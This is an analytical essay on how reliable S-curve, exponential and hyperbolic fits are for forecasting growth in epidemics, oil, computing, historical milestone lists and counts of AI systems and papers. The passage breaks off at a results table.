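A curve-fitting program returns a specific date even when it has only early data. This can mislead forecasters, who would give very wide ranges and do little harm if the data contained no information and they knew it. Sandberg and colleagues simulated a contagion person by person and fitted a logistic curve to the cumulative cases at successive dates. Until the true midpoint, at about time 20, the fitted midpoint stayed close to the date of the forecast and moved forward with it, so a forecaster who repeated the exercise would have concluded each time that growth was just passing its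 peak.

An error in the midpoint carries over to the ceiling. If the fitted midpoint is roughly now, the fitted ceiling is roughly twice the present level. Sandberg and colleagues have observed that early estimates of the ceiling tend toward this value, though the true ceiling was often far higher.

Data from after the midpoint reveal more about the ceiling than about the growth rate. Daly and colleagues, whose method Sandberg and colleagues describe, calculated how strongly a growth curve responds to each of its parameters over time. Early on, the curve responds to the growth rate k and hardly at all to the ceiling. After the midpoint, it responds to the ceiling and hardly at all to k, because a curve that has nearly levelled off is already close to its ceiling, and changing k barely affects its height.

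Epidemics show the same switch. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* found that the estimated final size of the Zika outbreaks in Brazil in 2015 and 2016 settled down only when the data ran slightly past the turning point. *Is West Africa Approaching a Catastrophic Phase* is more favourable to logistic curves. It fitted them to cumulative Ebola cases in Liberia in 2014 and found that the exponential phase was over, which agreed with the latest case reports as of 23 October, and that predictions had varied more in the earlier stages. A logistic fit can therefore be a good way to confirm a slowdown that has already happened.

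In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that oil production would peak around 1970 in the United States and between 1985 and 2000 worldwide. He expected annual production to follow a bell-shaped curve, which results when cumulative production follows a logistic curve. Production in individual regions often has this shape. Since then, many forecasters have predicted that global "peak oil" was imminent, but production has kept rising.

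Oil should have been easy to forecast, because there are plenty of data, the amount in the ground is finite, and the last of it will cost too much to extract. Forecasters knew that a ceiling existed but not where it was. Their record is not a clean test of curve fitting, though, because some of them used other methods.

Sandberg and colleagues found similar errors in forecasts of COVID-19. In July 2020, Wang and colleagues used a logistic model and machine learning to predict that the pandemic would peak in late October with a total of 14.12 million infections worldwide. By September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many. Part of the error came from later waves that the model didn't include. Sandberg and colleagues had no complete set of COVID-19 forecasts, so they could show from examples that the error is common but couldn't estimate its frequency.

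### Choosing a curve, and what helps

Researchers can choose a type of S-curve by fitting several to the data and keeping the one with the smallest errors, but this may not identify the right type. Meade and Islam (1998), in *Technological Forecasting*, tested this method. They collected 29 models from the literature on forecasting technology and divided them into three classes according to when growth is fastest. They then simulated data from known models to check whether measures of fit would identify the right one.

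Meade and Islam found it easier to identify a class of possible models than the best model, and measures of fit alone were an inadequate guide. Because they could not reliably choose the best model, they combined the forecasts of several, and the combinations tended to do better than the individual models in them. So even if a logistic curve has the smallest errors among the two or three curves a study tried, that doesn't establish that the technology follows a logistic curve.

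The choice of curve affects the estimated dates. *Model Selection and Evaluation Based on Emerging Infectious Disease Data Sets* compared several curves on the Ebola figures for Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and the whole region, and the best one varied by data set. For Liberia and Sierra Leone it was the Richards curve, a logistic curve with an extra parameter that makes it asymmetric. Using a Gompertz curve for those two countries could have put the turning point too early.

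Sandberg and colleagues' simplest remedy is to avoid forecasting with S-curves. They accept that businesses and governments often can't wait for better evidence, so most of their other remedies bring in knowledge from outside the data.

Knowing the growth rate, k, in advance helps somewhat in estimating the ceiling. One simulation estimated the ceiling 500 times, each time from five noisy points in the first half of a logistic curve whose true ceiling was 1. The average estimate was 0.88 when k was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. The benefit is smaller than these averages suggest, because individual estimates varied more when k was known, with a standard deviation of 0.19 against 0.14. The method also only allowed ceilings between 0 and 2, which ruled out very large errors.

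Knowing the curve's ceiling helps more. A disease can't infect more people than there are, and a product can't reach more than 100% of households. Tátrai and Várallyay proposed that forecasts become reliable once the curve has passed a third of its ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues point out that the ceilings estimated in that work were far too low, so a forecaster could believe a curve had passed the one-third mark when it had not. The rule is only worth trying if the ceiling comes from independent evidence, which is difficult to think of for the number of papers on language models.

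If the damping is symmetric, the second half of the curve mirrors the first, so data up to the midpoint are enough to estimate the rest. But assuming symmetry requires a reason that doesn't come from the first half of the curve.

Without such knowledge, Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating a ceiling estimated before the midpoint as a lower bound. Theodore Modis has proposed a related method of fitting the curve several times with different weights on the data points and keeping the highest ceiling. An estimate used as a lower bound may still be too high if damping is strong from the start and then weakens. Sandberg and colleagues also caution that the midpoint may not have arrived yet, which they admit is useful but not very informative.

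### A bend without a ceiling

Data that show growth slowing could be the first half of an S-curve, or they could reflect a shift from one exponential rate to a lower one. A quantity that doubles every year and later doubles every two years bends on a logarithmic chart without approaching a ceiling.

Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, found that this ambiguity limited forecasts of COVID-19 in Spain. They added confinement to a standard epidemic model, so that people who could catch the disease moved into lockdown at one rate and out of it at another. If confinement is strong enough, the curve of active cases bends, peaks and falls. If it is too weak, the curve still bends as growth slows for a while, but cases then settle into a second exponential phase.

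Researchers fitted an epidemic model to Spain's active cases from 1 to 29 March 2020, a period in which the country closed its schools (11 March) and imposed a strict lockdown (14 March). They found the full range of parameter values compatible with the data, rather than a single best fit. The model matched the past well, but its forecasts ranged from a flattening curve to exponential growth. The lockdown would bring the epidemic to a peak in 26% of the compatible cases and would only slow it in the other 74%.

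In the middle of the range, the daily growth rate falls from about 40% to about 2%, so the time cases take to double rises from less than two days to about a month. Someone looking at the curve between these two phases would see growth slow sharply and might easily expect a peak.

Cases did peak, around 18 April. But the government had closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, the day after the last data point, so the peak doesn't show that the 74% was wrong. Such forecasts are also difficult because people can change the process while it is running, as the government did here. In technology, firms can do this by raising or cutting their spending on research.

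More accurate data would not have removed the problem. Castro and colleagues generated complete, error-free data from their own model, with parameter values for which confinement fails to stop the epidemic. When they fitted the model to the growing phase, the forecasts compatible with the data still varied widely, and 3% of them wrongly showed the epidemic under control. Adding more data points didn't always narrow the range. The epidemic's end date also remained uncertain after the peak. With data up to 9 May, the possible dates for active cases to fall below 1,000 spanned about three months.

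These percentages don't apply to counts of AI papers, because an epidemic model has mechanisms that a paper count doesn't. But in both cases, a fall in the growth rate is compatible with either a ceiling or slower exponential growth. Comparing a logistic curve with a single exponential leaves out the second possibility.

### Running totals and false precision

Fitting a curve to a running total makes all these uncertainties look smaller than they are. Suppose a health office records 110 cases in a week that had 100. The error makes one point 10 too high on a chart of weekly cases, but on a chart of running totals it makes that point and every later one 10 too high. The later points still line up smoothly, so a curve can pass close to all of them and the error no longer shows.

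King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues measured the effect in *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens* (2015). They simulated 500 outbreaks at each of three levels of measurement error, using a model in which chance affects who infects whom. They then fitted a model without chance to the weekly counts and to the running totals, and estimated how many people each case infects at the start of an outbreak.

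On average, both kinds of data gave fairly accurate estimates, but their margins of error differed. A 99% confidence interval should contain the true value in 99% of data sets, but the intervals calculated from running totals contained it in only about 25%.

King and colleagues give three reasons. First, the statistical method assumes that errors at different dates are independent, which they aren't in running totals. Second, adding up the counts smooths them, so the estimated measurement error is far too small. Third, the model leaves out chance, so the uncertainty about the future grows much too slowly. The first two problems would affect a running total of papers as much as one of patients, though the 25% figure comes from this model.

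Real forecasts of the 2014 Ebola epidemic had the same problem. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* (2015) reviewed published estimates of how contagious the disease was. The typical confidence interval was about 85% narrower in the 11 models that used running totals than in the five that used figures such as weekly counts. The two groups probably differed in other ways too, but the gap is in the direction the simulations would predict.

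King and colleagues advise researchers never to fit models to cumulative data. Sandberg and colleagues say that for S-curves it is nearly always better to fit the cumulative curve, because the calculation is more numerically stable. These recommendations address different problems. Using cumulative data may make the best-fitting curve easier to find, but the margin of error from an ordinary fit to such data is unreliable. The margin of error matters more in Jin and colleagues' comparison, because their argument depends on the size of the gap between two fits.

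### When waves add up

Kurzweil's theory is about a succession of S-curves, not the single curve discussed so far. He counts five methods in computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He argues that a new method has taken over at least four times when the old one approached its limits, turning a series of S-curves into a continuing exponential.

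For example, suppose the first wave of a technology has a ceiling of 10 and a midpoint in year 10. Each later wave comes ten years after the one before and has ten times its ceiling. Every wave has a width of two years, and the level of the technology is the sum of the waves. The table shows this total with four waves and with five.

| Year | Four waves | Five waves |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
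| 20 | 67 | 67 |
| 30 | 676 | 681 |
| 35 | 1,793 | 1,848 |
| 40 | 6,103 | 6,773 |
| 45 | 10,351 | 17,937 |
| 50 | 11,043 | 61,043 |
| 60 | 11,110 | 110,440 |

Up to year 40, the total grows roughly tenfold every decade in both columns, though no single wave grows exponentially for long. On a logarithmic chart, the total would look like a straight line with slight ripples. If the waves kept coming at the same interval and with the same tenfold increase, that line would continue indefinitely.

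An analyst with data up to year 35 could fit four logistic curves to either column and get an excellent match, since the two totals differ by only 3%. The model would predict a ceiling of 11,110, the sum of the four ceilings. If a fifth wave is coming, the prediction for year 60 is too low by a factor of ten.

A sum of finitely many logistic curves always levels off, so when Jin and colleagues fit a multi-logistic model to the history of AI, the final levelling-off comes from their choice of model. The data can affect when it happens and how high the ceiling is, but not whether there is one. A good fit with several waves is therefore compatible with Kurzweil's theory, which also predicts several waves in the past.

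Kurzweil's theory also depends on the size and spacing of the waves. If every wave in the example had a ceiling of 10, the total would grow linearly, by 10 each decade. If the ceilings increased tenfold but the gaps between waves kept lengthening, growth would be slower than exponential. If each gap were half as long as the one before, starting with ten years, infinitely many waves would fit into 20 years and growth would be hyperbolic. Kurzweil believes that computing has grown faster than exponentially, which would require the waves to come closer together or to increase in size by ever larger factors.

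To explain why the next wave should be so much bigger, Kurzweil addresses the objection that exponential growth always runs out of resources, as it does for rabbits in a new habitat. He replies that technology's main resources, the tools from the previous stage and the variety of human ingenuity and market conditions, are "relatively unbounded". He accepts that matter and energy limit growth, but doesn't expect it to reach that limit this century. In 2001, he expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional chips to take over.

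Kurzweil's account of one computing method replacing another is a reason to expect new waves of growth, but it can't be used to predict their size or timing. His evidence is also less general than he suggests, because five methods give only four changeovers and he chose a technology that had kept improving for a century. A fair test would include technologies that levelled off and had no successor.

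### When waves multiply

New methods can add to old ones instead of replacing them. Kurzweil notes that independent innovations multiply each other's effects. A better type of circuit, more efficient wiring and a faster processor design each make a computer faster by some factor, and these factors multiply. Growth can then be exponential even if the waves don't get bigger, for example if one arrives every ten years and each makes the technology ten times better.

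Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, use a multiplicative model to question METR's finding that AI capabilities grow exponentially. They treat a language model's ability as the product of two technologies. One is the base model, which improved as companies made it larger and trained it on more data. The other is training the model to reason step by step before it answers, which OpenAI introduced with its o1 model in 2024. They argue that progress in base models had slowed by the time reasoning training arrived, and that the shift to reasoning kept overall growth looking exponential.

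Their Theorem 3.1 describes what happens in general. It takes k technologies (k is now a number of technologies, not a growth rate), each following a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 and a width of 1. The midpoints are evenly spaced at α, 2α, 3α and so on up to kα, where the spacing α is at least 2. Overall capability is the product of all k curves:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

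where x is time and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is the logistic curve with its midpoint at 0.

Well before its midpoint, each curve grows like exp(x). Before time 0, all of them are in this phase, so their product grows like exp(kx). As each technology passes its midpoint, it levels off and stops contributing to growth, so the growth rate drops from k to k − 1, then to k − 2, and so on. The theorem shows that after the last midpoint, f stays between 1/4 and 1, so it can rise by at most a factor of four from then on.

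With three technologies and a spacing of 5, capability grows about 1.6 million-fold from time 0 to time 5, then 22,000-fold, 150-fold and twofold over the next three periods of that length. This looks like explosive growth that stops suddenly on an ordinary chart, but a logarithmic chart shows the slowdown long before the end. Ge and colleagues write that progress continues exponentially until the final midpoint, but they also say that the base of the exponential shrinks as it continues. The second description is more accurate, because the logarithm of f approximately follows a downward-bending parabola between the first midpoint and the last.

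The theorem implies that if AI progress were a product of this kind, its percentage growth rate should fall each time one of the technologies passed its midpoint. Researchers could check this, and a growth rate that stayed constant or rose as several technologies passed their midpoints would count against the model.

It would not count against multiplicative models in general, though. In the theorem, every technology grows exponentially from the beginning, including those whose midpoints are far in the future. That assumption is strange for something like reasoning training, which companies took up only recently. In the model that Ge and colleagues fit to data, the reasoning term instead multiplies capability by 1 before the technology arrives and by more as it improves. A wave of that type adds almost nothing to early growth, so the early data contain almost no information about how many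 waves are still to come.

The theorem proves that growth stops after the last midpoint, but it assumes that a last midpoint exists. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this, saying that progress will level off unless there are significant breakthroughs. They leave it to experts in the field to judge whether to expect another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning. They interpret METR's exponential forecast as a prediction that breakthroughs will continue. They also consider the multiplicative assumption plausible but say that validating it will take substantial work.

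Kurzweil agrees with Ge and colleagues on most of the mathematics. Both expect individual technologies to level off and think a succession of them can look exponential. They disagree on whether new waves of technology will keep coming and how large they will be.

The total improvement from successive waves depends on their size as much as their number. Suppose the first wave multiplies capability by 10, and each later wave gives half as much improvement as the one before, measured on a logarithmic scale. The second then multiplies capability by 3.2, the third by 1.8 and the fourth by 1.3. Even with infinitely many waves, the total improvement would never exceed a factor of 100. If instead every wave multiplied capability by 10 and the waves came at equal intervals, growth would be exponential with no ceiling.

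A curve fitted to the total shows the next wave only once it is well under way. In the example with five waves, the fifth adds 3% to the total 15 years before its midpoint and 11% 10 years before. To detect it sooner, researchers would have to measure the new method separately, for instance by comparing systems that use it with otherwise similar systems that don't. Repeating this for each new method would show whether the gains were holding steady or shrinking, and how long each took to arrive.

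## Lists of historical milestones

Testing for accelerating change requires data on technology in general, and several writers have sought it in lists of historical turning points. These lists start with the taming of fire, or even the first stars, and end with the internet or AI. Their entries get closer together towards the present. In 2002 Theodore Modis fitted both an exponential and a logistic curve to such a list. Each curve gave dates for the next turning points, and some of those dates have now passed.

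### How a list becomes a curve

A list of dates has no quantity to plot, so Modis had to derive one. He defined the importance of a milestone as the complexity it adds to the world multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He then assumed that the greatest milestones are all about equally important. Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, a paper that first appeared in a journal in 2022 and reproduces the 2002 results, gives the formula:

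ΔC = I/ΔT

Here ΔC is the complexity that a milestone adds, ΔT is the gap before the next one, and I is the importance they all share. If I is 1, a milestone adds 0.02 units when the next one follows after 50 years, and 0.04 units when it follows after 25. These figures are just the reciprocals of the gaps, and nobody measures complexity separately.

The result therefore depends heavily on which milestones are on the list. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, recalls someone telling him that he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the internet. Suppose he had added it at its founding in 2004, nine years after his date for the internet. The internet would then have added 0.11 units of complexity, about three times as much as any milestone on his latest list.

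*Global Society as Singularity and Point of Transition to the New Phase* objects that such lists "arbitrarily combine dissimilar transformations", such as the Cambrian explosion, the urban revolution and the arrival of electricity. On this view, exact calculations with loosely defined events cannot establish a mathematical singularity. Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, accepts that equal importance is a simplification, but defends it by arguing that each milestone was transformative enough to reshape later human development. That is a good reason to think the milestones were all large, but it doesn't show that they were equally important.

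A constant pattern in the gaps between milestones produces a particular growth law. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber divided the past 40,000 years into intervals between turning points, each half as long as the one before. The intervals converge on 2040, and he allowed an error of about 10% on each date. The table shows the later part of his list, with complexity calculated by Modis's formula.

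| Year | Turning point | Years to the next | Years left to 2040 | Complexity added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1400 | Renaissance, printing in the West | 320 | 640 | 0.003 |
| 1720 | Enlightenment, first steam engines | 160 | 320 | 0.006 |
| 1880 | Electricity, combustion engines | 80 | 160 | 0.013 |
| 1960 | Commercial computers, spacecraft | 40 | 80 | 0.025 |
| 2000 | Personal computers, World Wide Web | 20 | 40 | 0.05 |
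| 2020 | Still in the future when he wrote | 10 | 20 | 0.1 |

Complexity doubles from each milestone to the next, so it grows exponentially when plotted against the milestone's number. But because infinitely many milestones fall before 2040, the growth is hyperbolic when plotted against the calendar year.

This is true of any constant ratio. If each gap is r times as long as the one before, with r below 1, then a gap of g years and all the gaps after it last g/(1 − r) years in total. So when x years remain before the end date, the next gap is (1 − r)x years long. The rate of milestones, which is 1 divided by the gap, is

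C/x, with C = 1/(1 − r)

This is the formula for a hyperbola, and with halving gaps C is 2.

Modis uses milestone numbers instead of dates because recent milestones are too close together for either an exponential or a logistic curve in calendar time to describe them adequately. His "exponential" is therefore a hyperbola when time is measured in years.

### Kurzweil's chart and Korotayev's hyperbola

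Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* includes a chart called "Countdown to Singularity". For each major event in evolution and technology, it plots the time until the next event against how long ago the event happened. Kurzweil described the acceleration of these events as exponential.

Andrey Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, argues that it is hyperbolic. He couldn't establish where the data for the Countdown chart came from, so he analysed a companion chart in the same book, "Canonical Milestones", which takes its dates from Modis. He converted each gap into a rate by dividing 1 by the gap. This is exactly Modis's measure of complexity with I set to 1, but Korotayev plotted it against calendar time. The best fit was

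y = 2.054/(2029 − t)

where y is the number of milestones per year and t is the year. It reaches infinity in 2029. A constant of 2.054 means that each gap is about 51% as long as the one before, which is close to Schmidhuber's halving.

*The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective. A Re-analysis*, a longer version of Korotayev's analysis, compares this result with a list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov. Panov's list begins with the origin of life and contains 20 transitions, compared with 27 on Modis's. The two men worked independently and used no source in common. Modis used Western works in English, while 18 of Panov's 30 references were by Russian scientists. Their choices hardly correspond for long stretches of prehistory. Yet a hyperbola fitted Panov's list about as well as Modis's, with an end date of 2027.

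Korotayev was astonished by how closely the curves fitted, with an R-squared of 0.999 for Modis's dates. This score is less impressive than it looks because it comes from a regression on logarithms, and the rates range from one milestone in six billion years to one in 45 years. Over such a range, R-squared would still be about 0.98 if the individual rates were typically wrong by a factor of two.

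The fit also does little to determine the end date. The Renaissance comes 539 years before 2000 on Modis's list, so moving the end date from 2000 to 2029 lengthens the time between the Renaissance and the end date by only 5%. For the age of Buddha and the Greek city-states, the difference is about 1%. Only the last few milestones can distinguish one end date in this period from another.

Small differences in method can move the calculated end date by decades. Panov analysed his own list, found that each phase was about 2.67 times shorter than the one before, and calculated an end date of 2004, 23 years earlier than Korotayev's result from the same list. Sergey Grinchenko, who published a similar calculation in 2001, got 1981. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams got 1921 by one calculation and 2025 by another. The close agreement between Korotayev's own dates, which are two years apart, is therefore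 at least partly luck, and he warns against taking such agreement too seriously.

#### Why Korotayev expects a slowdown

Korotayev reads the date around 2029 as a turning point after which technological development slows down, not as the moment it becomes infinitely fast, and he thinks the slowdown began decades ago. He models this on world population, which has followed something closer to a logistic curve since it stopped following von Foerster's hyperbola in the early 1970s.

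He also gives a reason why milestones should do the same. He reports Alexey Fomin's calculation that population grew by a similar factor, about 2.8, from each of Panov's transitions in human history to the next. The time between transitions shrank by roughly the same factor. If both hold, the rate of milestones is proportional to the number of people. This agrees with the economist Michael Kremer's argument that a larger population contains more potential inventors. Once population stops accelerating, the rate of milestones should stop accelerating too.

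The population argument is a better argument for a slowdown than the fitted curve because it gives a cause. But it can't explain why the same hyperbola fits the billions of years before people existed. It would also stop applying in an intelligence explosion, when machines would do much of the inventing.

### What happened to Modis's forecasts

Modis's 2002 study used 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet, distilled from thirteen sources. Exponential and logistic curves fit them about equally well, except for the most recent gap. The exponential implied about 29 years between the 1950 milestone (nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor) and the next one, but the gap on the list was 45 years. The two curves gave very different dates for the five milestones that would follow the list.

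| Milestone after the internet | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2009 | 2033 |
| Second | 2015 | 2078 |
| Third | 2018 | 2146 |
| Fourth | 2020 | 2270 |
| Fifth | 2021 | 2515 |

In his 2022 paper, Modis wrote that none of the five milestones predicted from the exponential curve had arrived. He said there had been many small milestones, but nothing like the internet, DNA or nuclear energy. He concluded that the logistic curve was right, and that complexity was at its maximum and would soon begin to decline.

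Modis chose the list and also judged whether anything new belonged on it, so a critic could dispute the count. But adding the smartphone or gene editing would not have saved the exponential. The gaps between milestones on that curve shrink by a constant ratio and, by the formula above, reach zero in about 2021. To fit the curve, there would have to be an unlimited number of events as important as the internet by then, which is impossible.

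The failure is evidence against that particular hyperbola, but not against exponential growth in calendar time, because Modis never fitted such a curve to these milestones. It also doesn't refute Korotayev's version, which fits nearly the same dates and ends eight years later. His formula puts the milestones after the internet in about 2012, 2020 and 2024, with infinitely many more by 2029. That looks just as unlikely, though he doesn't expect the curve to continue that far.

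#### AI joins the list

Modis had suggested that the 2033 milestone might be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and other fields. In 2025 he decided that AI had already arrived as a milestone, in 2023, and he considers it comparable to the internet, the transistor and the printing press. He now puts the next milestone between 2050 and 2052. The 2026 paper puts it at about 2050 and suggests that it will likely involve bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing.

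He says that AI came ten years earlier than the logistic curve forecast. How serious that error is depends on what the forecast was meant to predict. The gap after the internet was 28 years, while the logistic curve forecast 38 and the exponential forecast 14. The logistic forecast was closer, since it was too long by about a third and the exponential was too short by half. The logistic curve was also far closer on the number of milestones by 2023, as it forecast none and one was observed.

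The logistic's prediction of the peak was less accurate. The 2002 fit put the peak, which is the curve's midpoint, at the internet and predicted that each later milestone would add less complexity than the one before. The new fit puts it about 70% of the way from the internet to AI, or around 2015 if the time between them is divided evenly. The internet now falls just before the peak, and AI is expected to add slightly more complexity than the internet did. The midpoint moved later as data was added, which is common with fitted midpoints.

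The new curve also forecasts a faster pace. The old curve had one milestone between 1995 and 2050, while the new one has AI in 2023 and another milestone in about 2050. Modis says the results are largely compatible with those of 2002. Both fits peak near the present, but the second milestone after the internet has moved from 2078 to about 2050.

Modis has a physical argument for expecting complexity to peak. When cream is mixed into coffee, the state of the cup is simple to describe before and after mixing, and most complex in between. Entropy, roughly the system's disorder, rises along an S-curve, and complexity behaves like entropy's rate of change. He reasons that human complexity should also rise and fall. This argument applies most naturally to a closed system, but Modis describes the world his list covers as an open one. Even if human complexity must eventually decline, the comparison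 with coffee gives no date for the peak, which has to be estimated from the milestones.

He also cites annual population growth as support. It peaked in 1997, about 25 years before his peak in complexity, and that gap is roughly the time a newborn needs to grow up and start contributing. He presents this as suggestive, not as proof. The date of the complexity peak is partly a forecast, because AI's complexity depends on the date of a milestone that hasn't happened yet.

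### Thirteen gaps

The 2026 list has 14 milestones, from the domestication of fire 700,000 years ago to AI, with 13 gaps between them. Modis fitted the bell-shaped slope of a logistic curve to the complexity values. The fit has a midpoint at milestone 13.71 and a steepness of 0.8119 per milestone, equivalent to a width of about 1.23 milestones. His ceiling for accumulated complexity is 0.1849. The fit predicts a gap of 27 years after AI, which places the next milestone in 2050.

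The table compares the last gaps on the list with this curve. The final column shows a constant-ratio alternative, in which each gap is 43% as long as the one before. This ratio comes from a straight line fitted to the logarithms of all 13 gaps.

| Milestone | Year | Years to the next | Logistic fit | Constant ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9. Renaissance, printing | 1513 | 287 | 318 | 354 |
| 10. Industrial revolution | 1800 | 103 | 149 | 154 |
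| 11. Modern physics, electricity, cars | 1903 | 46 | 74 | 67 |
| 12. Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 1949 | 46 | 42 | 29 |
| 13. Internet, genome sequencing | 1995 | 28 | 29 | 13 |
| 14. AI, big data, social media | 2023 | not yet known | 27 | 5 |

Both curves overestimate the gaps after 1800 and 1903 by similar amounts. The logistic curve does clearly better only on the last two gaps, of 46 and 28 years, so almost all the evidence for a slowdown comes from them.

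The last gap on the list is 2.2 times as long as the constant ratio implies, but deviations of this size are not unusual. The gap between the first cities and the invention of writing, 4,620 years, is less than half as long as the ratio implies, and nobody treats it as evidence that the trend changed. The last two gaps are both longer than the ratio implies, which is somewhat stronger evidence of a slowdown than one long gap would be, but still weak.

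The dates are also uncertain enough to affect whether the list shows a slowdown. Modis gives a second set of dates based on all 128 events he collected, whereas the 2026 list uses only the 56 that appear at least twice. In the larger set, the last four gaps are 127, 55, 44 and 28 years, so the two equal gaps of 46 years disappear and every gap is shorter than the one before. The last milestone is even harder to date, because it combines AI with big data and social media, which were in wide use well before 2023. If Modis had dated that milestone to 2012, the last gap would be 17 years, 37% of the one before, and the slowdown would be hard to see.

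Modis reports an R-squared of 0.980 for the fit. On the scale he uses to calculate it, the first eight complexity values are at most about 3% of the value for the internet, so any curve that stays low for a long time and then rises will match them. The R-squared therefore mainly reflects how closely a curve with three adjustable parameters fits the last five points. Modis calculates errors from the spread of dates within each cluster, but he does not estimate systematic errors, such as a bias in what people put on lists.

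### Remembering the recent past

When Schmidhuber published his halving list, he warned that he might have picked out patterns that suited his wishes. He was born in 1963, was keen to witness the end point, and could not expect to live long past 2040. He thought Kurzweil's sources had a similar problem, because the historians were all contemporary.

Schmidhuber imagines a historian in 1525. Western printing dates from around 1444, Columbus reached America 48 years later, and the Reformation began about 24 years after that. The second gap is half the first, so the historian might conclude that history would converge around 1540. If the gaps keep halving, the time from the latest event to the end date always equals the last gap. A list that ends with two recent events close together will therefore put the end date in the near future.

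He suggests that such lists may reflect a general rule by which people, and perhaps whole societies, give the same amount of memory to each successively longer period of the past. The period from two to four lifetimes ago would get as much space as the period from four to eight. If a history book has room for one turning point in each period, its turning points will lie about one, two, four and eight lifetimes back. The gaps between them will halve towards the present even if important events have always happened at the same rate.

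Modis's procedure may add to the effect, because it would produce some acceleration whatever history had been like. He sorts the events into periods that get longer by a constant factor as they go back in time. In the list of 56 major events, he averages all the events in a period into a single milestone. Two great Stone Age inventions a few thousand years apart could therefore merge, while two recent inventions 50 years apart can count separately.

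Modis raised the memory objection himself in a 2012 book chapter, asking whether Edison, or people a thousand years from now, would rank Facebook or the internet as milestones. In 2025 he replied that the most important events are likely to be remembered, and that his forecasts depend mainly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, a period too short for anything so important to have been forgotten. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about forgetting, but it also means that the forecasts rest mainly on five gaps, and it doesn't address the opposite error of overrating recent events. He says that people recognised the importance of the internet and AI instantly, but a historian in 1525 could have said the same about the Reformation.

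In *How Singular Is the Twenty-First-Century Singularity?*, Korotayev discusses the objection in terms of the Weber–Fechner law, under which the strength of a sensation rises with the logarithm of the stimulus. People therefore notice proportional differences more than absolute ones. If the law applied to time, the difference between 100 and 200 years ago would feel as large as the difference between 1,000 and 2,000 years ago. Korotayev grants that this effect can produce lists with a hyperbolic shape.

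The end dates of the fitted curves don't settle whether the acceleration is real or an effect of memory. A pure memory effect should make the milestones converge on the compiler's own time, which was around 2000 for both Modis and Panov, while the curves end in 2027 and 2029. But that gap is only about a generation. If people need a few decades to tell which recent events were important, they will list fewer of them, and the point of convergence will move into the future by about that much. The independence of the two lists doesn't settle the question either, because both men were looking back from the same period.

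Korotayev's best evidence that the acceleration in the lists isn't purely an illusion is population growth. Historical population figures are uncertain, but they don't depend on which inventions people find memorable, and they followed a hyperbola for centuries. He also finds a correlation of 0.997 between population and the rate of Panov's milestones, but this adds little because any two series that rise steeply at the same time will correlate strongly. The population record does make it likely that human history really accelerated until about 1970. It doesn't show how much of the acceleration in the lists is real, or whether technology has slowed down since population growth did.

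Future milestones could soon distinguish between the two readings of Modis's latest list. If the gaps keep shrinking by the same ratio, another event as important as the internet is due in 2028 or 2029, and the gaps shrink to nothing by about 2033. On the logistic curve, no event of that importance occurs until 2050. A decade without such an event would rule out the constant ratio, much as the years to 2021 ruled out the exponential of 2002. If a strong candidate appears sooner, someone will have to decide whether it belongs on the list, and Modis's forecast may need a second revision.

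## Fitting S-curves to counts of AI systems and papers

Counts of AI systems and papers are yearly figures, so they avoid one problem with milestone lists, where researchers have to derive a quantity from the dates. Jin and colleagues fitted a sum of S-curves to such counts in a February 2025 preprint. The preprint names the journal *Physica A*, and Shimabukuro (2025), an article written with the help of several chatbots, dates the journal version to 15 April 2025.

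### The data and the model

The main dataset is a running total of "famous" AI systems from the statistics website Our World in Data, with 60 data points between 1950 and 2023. Jin and colleagues fitted curves to the total and to three parts of it: systems built by academia, by industry, and by the two in collaboration. A second dataset, with 16 data points, gives the running total of AI papers on arXiv from 2008 to 2023, both overall and for eight fields such as computer vision and robotics. Two smaller datasets cover things AI depends on. One is the average number of transistors in new graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train most AI models, from 1982 to 2022. The other is the number of internet users from 1992 to 2020.

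For the systems, they used a multi-logistic model, which adds up several logistic curves:

L(t) = a0 + a1/(1 + exp(−(t − m1)/w1)) + a2/(1 + exp(−(t − m2)/w2)) + a3/(1 + exp(−(t − m3)/w3))

Each wave has its own ceiling a, midpoint m and width w, and a0 is a starting level. The study fits three waves to the counts of all systems and of academic systems, to match the three booms in AI's history. It fits two to the counts for industry and collaborations, because the first boom took place almost entirely in universities. It bases the number of waves on this history and doesn't compare two, three and four waves to see how many the data support.

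Before fitting the sum, they fitted a separate logistic curve to each boom. These curves matched the data well except where one boom started before the previous one had finished. The sum matched the data better there because overlapping booms add together.

The parameters were fitted with the Levenberg–Marquardt algorithm, a standard least-squares method. It starts from a guess, calculates how each predicted value would respond to a small change in each parameter, and uses this to choose a change that should reduce the sum of the squared errors. A damping number makes the steps shorter when they fail to reduce the errors and longer when they succeed. The process repeats until the sum stops falling. The method finds the best values near the initial guess, which may not be the best overall when a curve has many parameters.

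They scored each fit by R-squared, the AIC, what they call the reduced chi-square, and the mean absolute percentage error. Their reduced chi-square is the sum of the squared errors divided by the difference between the number of data points and the number of parameters. Its square root is roughly the model's typical error, measured in systems. The mean absolute percentage error averages the errors as shares of the true values, so it gives a miss of one system in ten the same weight as a miss of 70 in 700. The other three scores depend mostly on the recent years, when the totals were large.

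### The results

The multi-logistic model has the lowest AIC on all four series.

| Series | Multi-logistic | Log-periodic power law | One logistic | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
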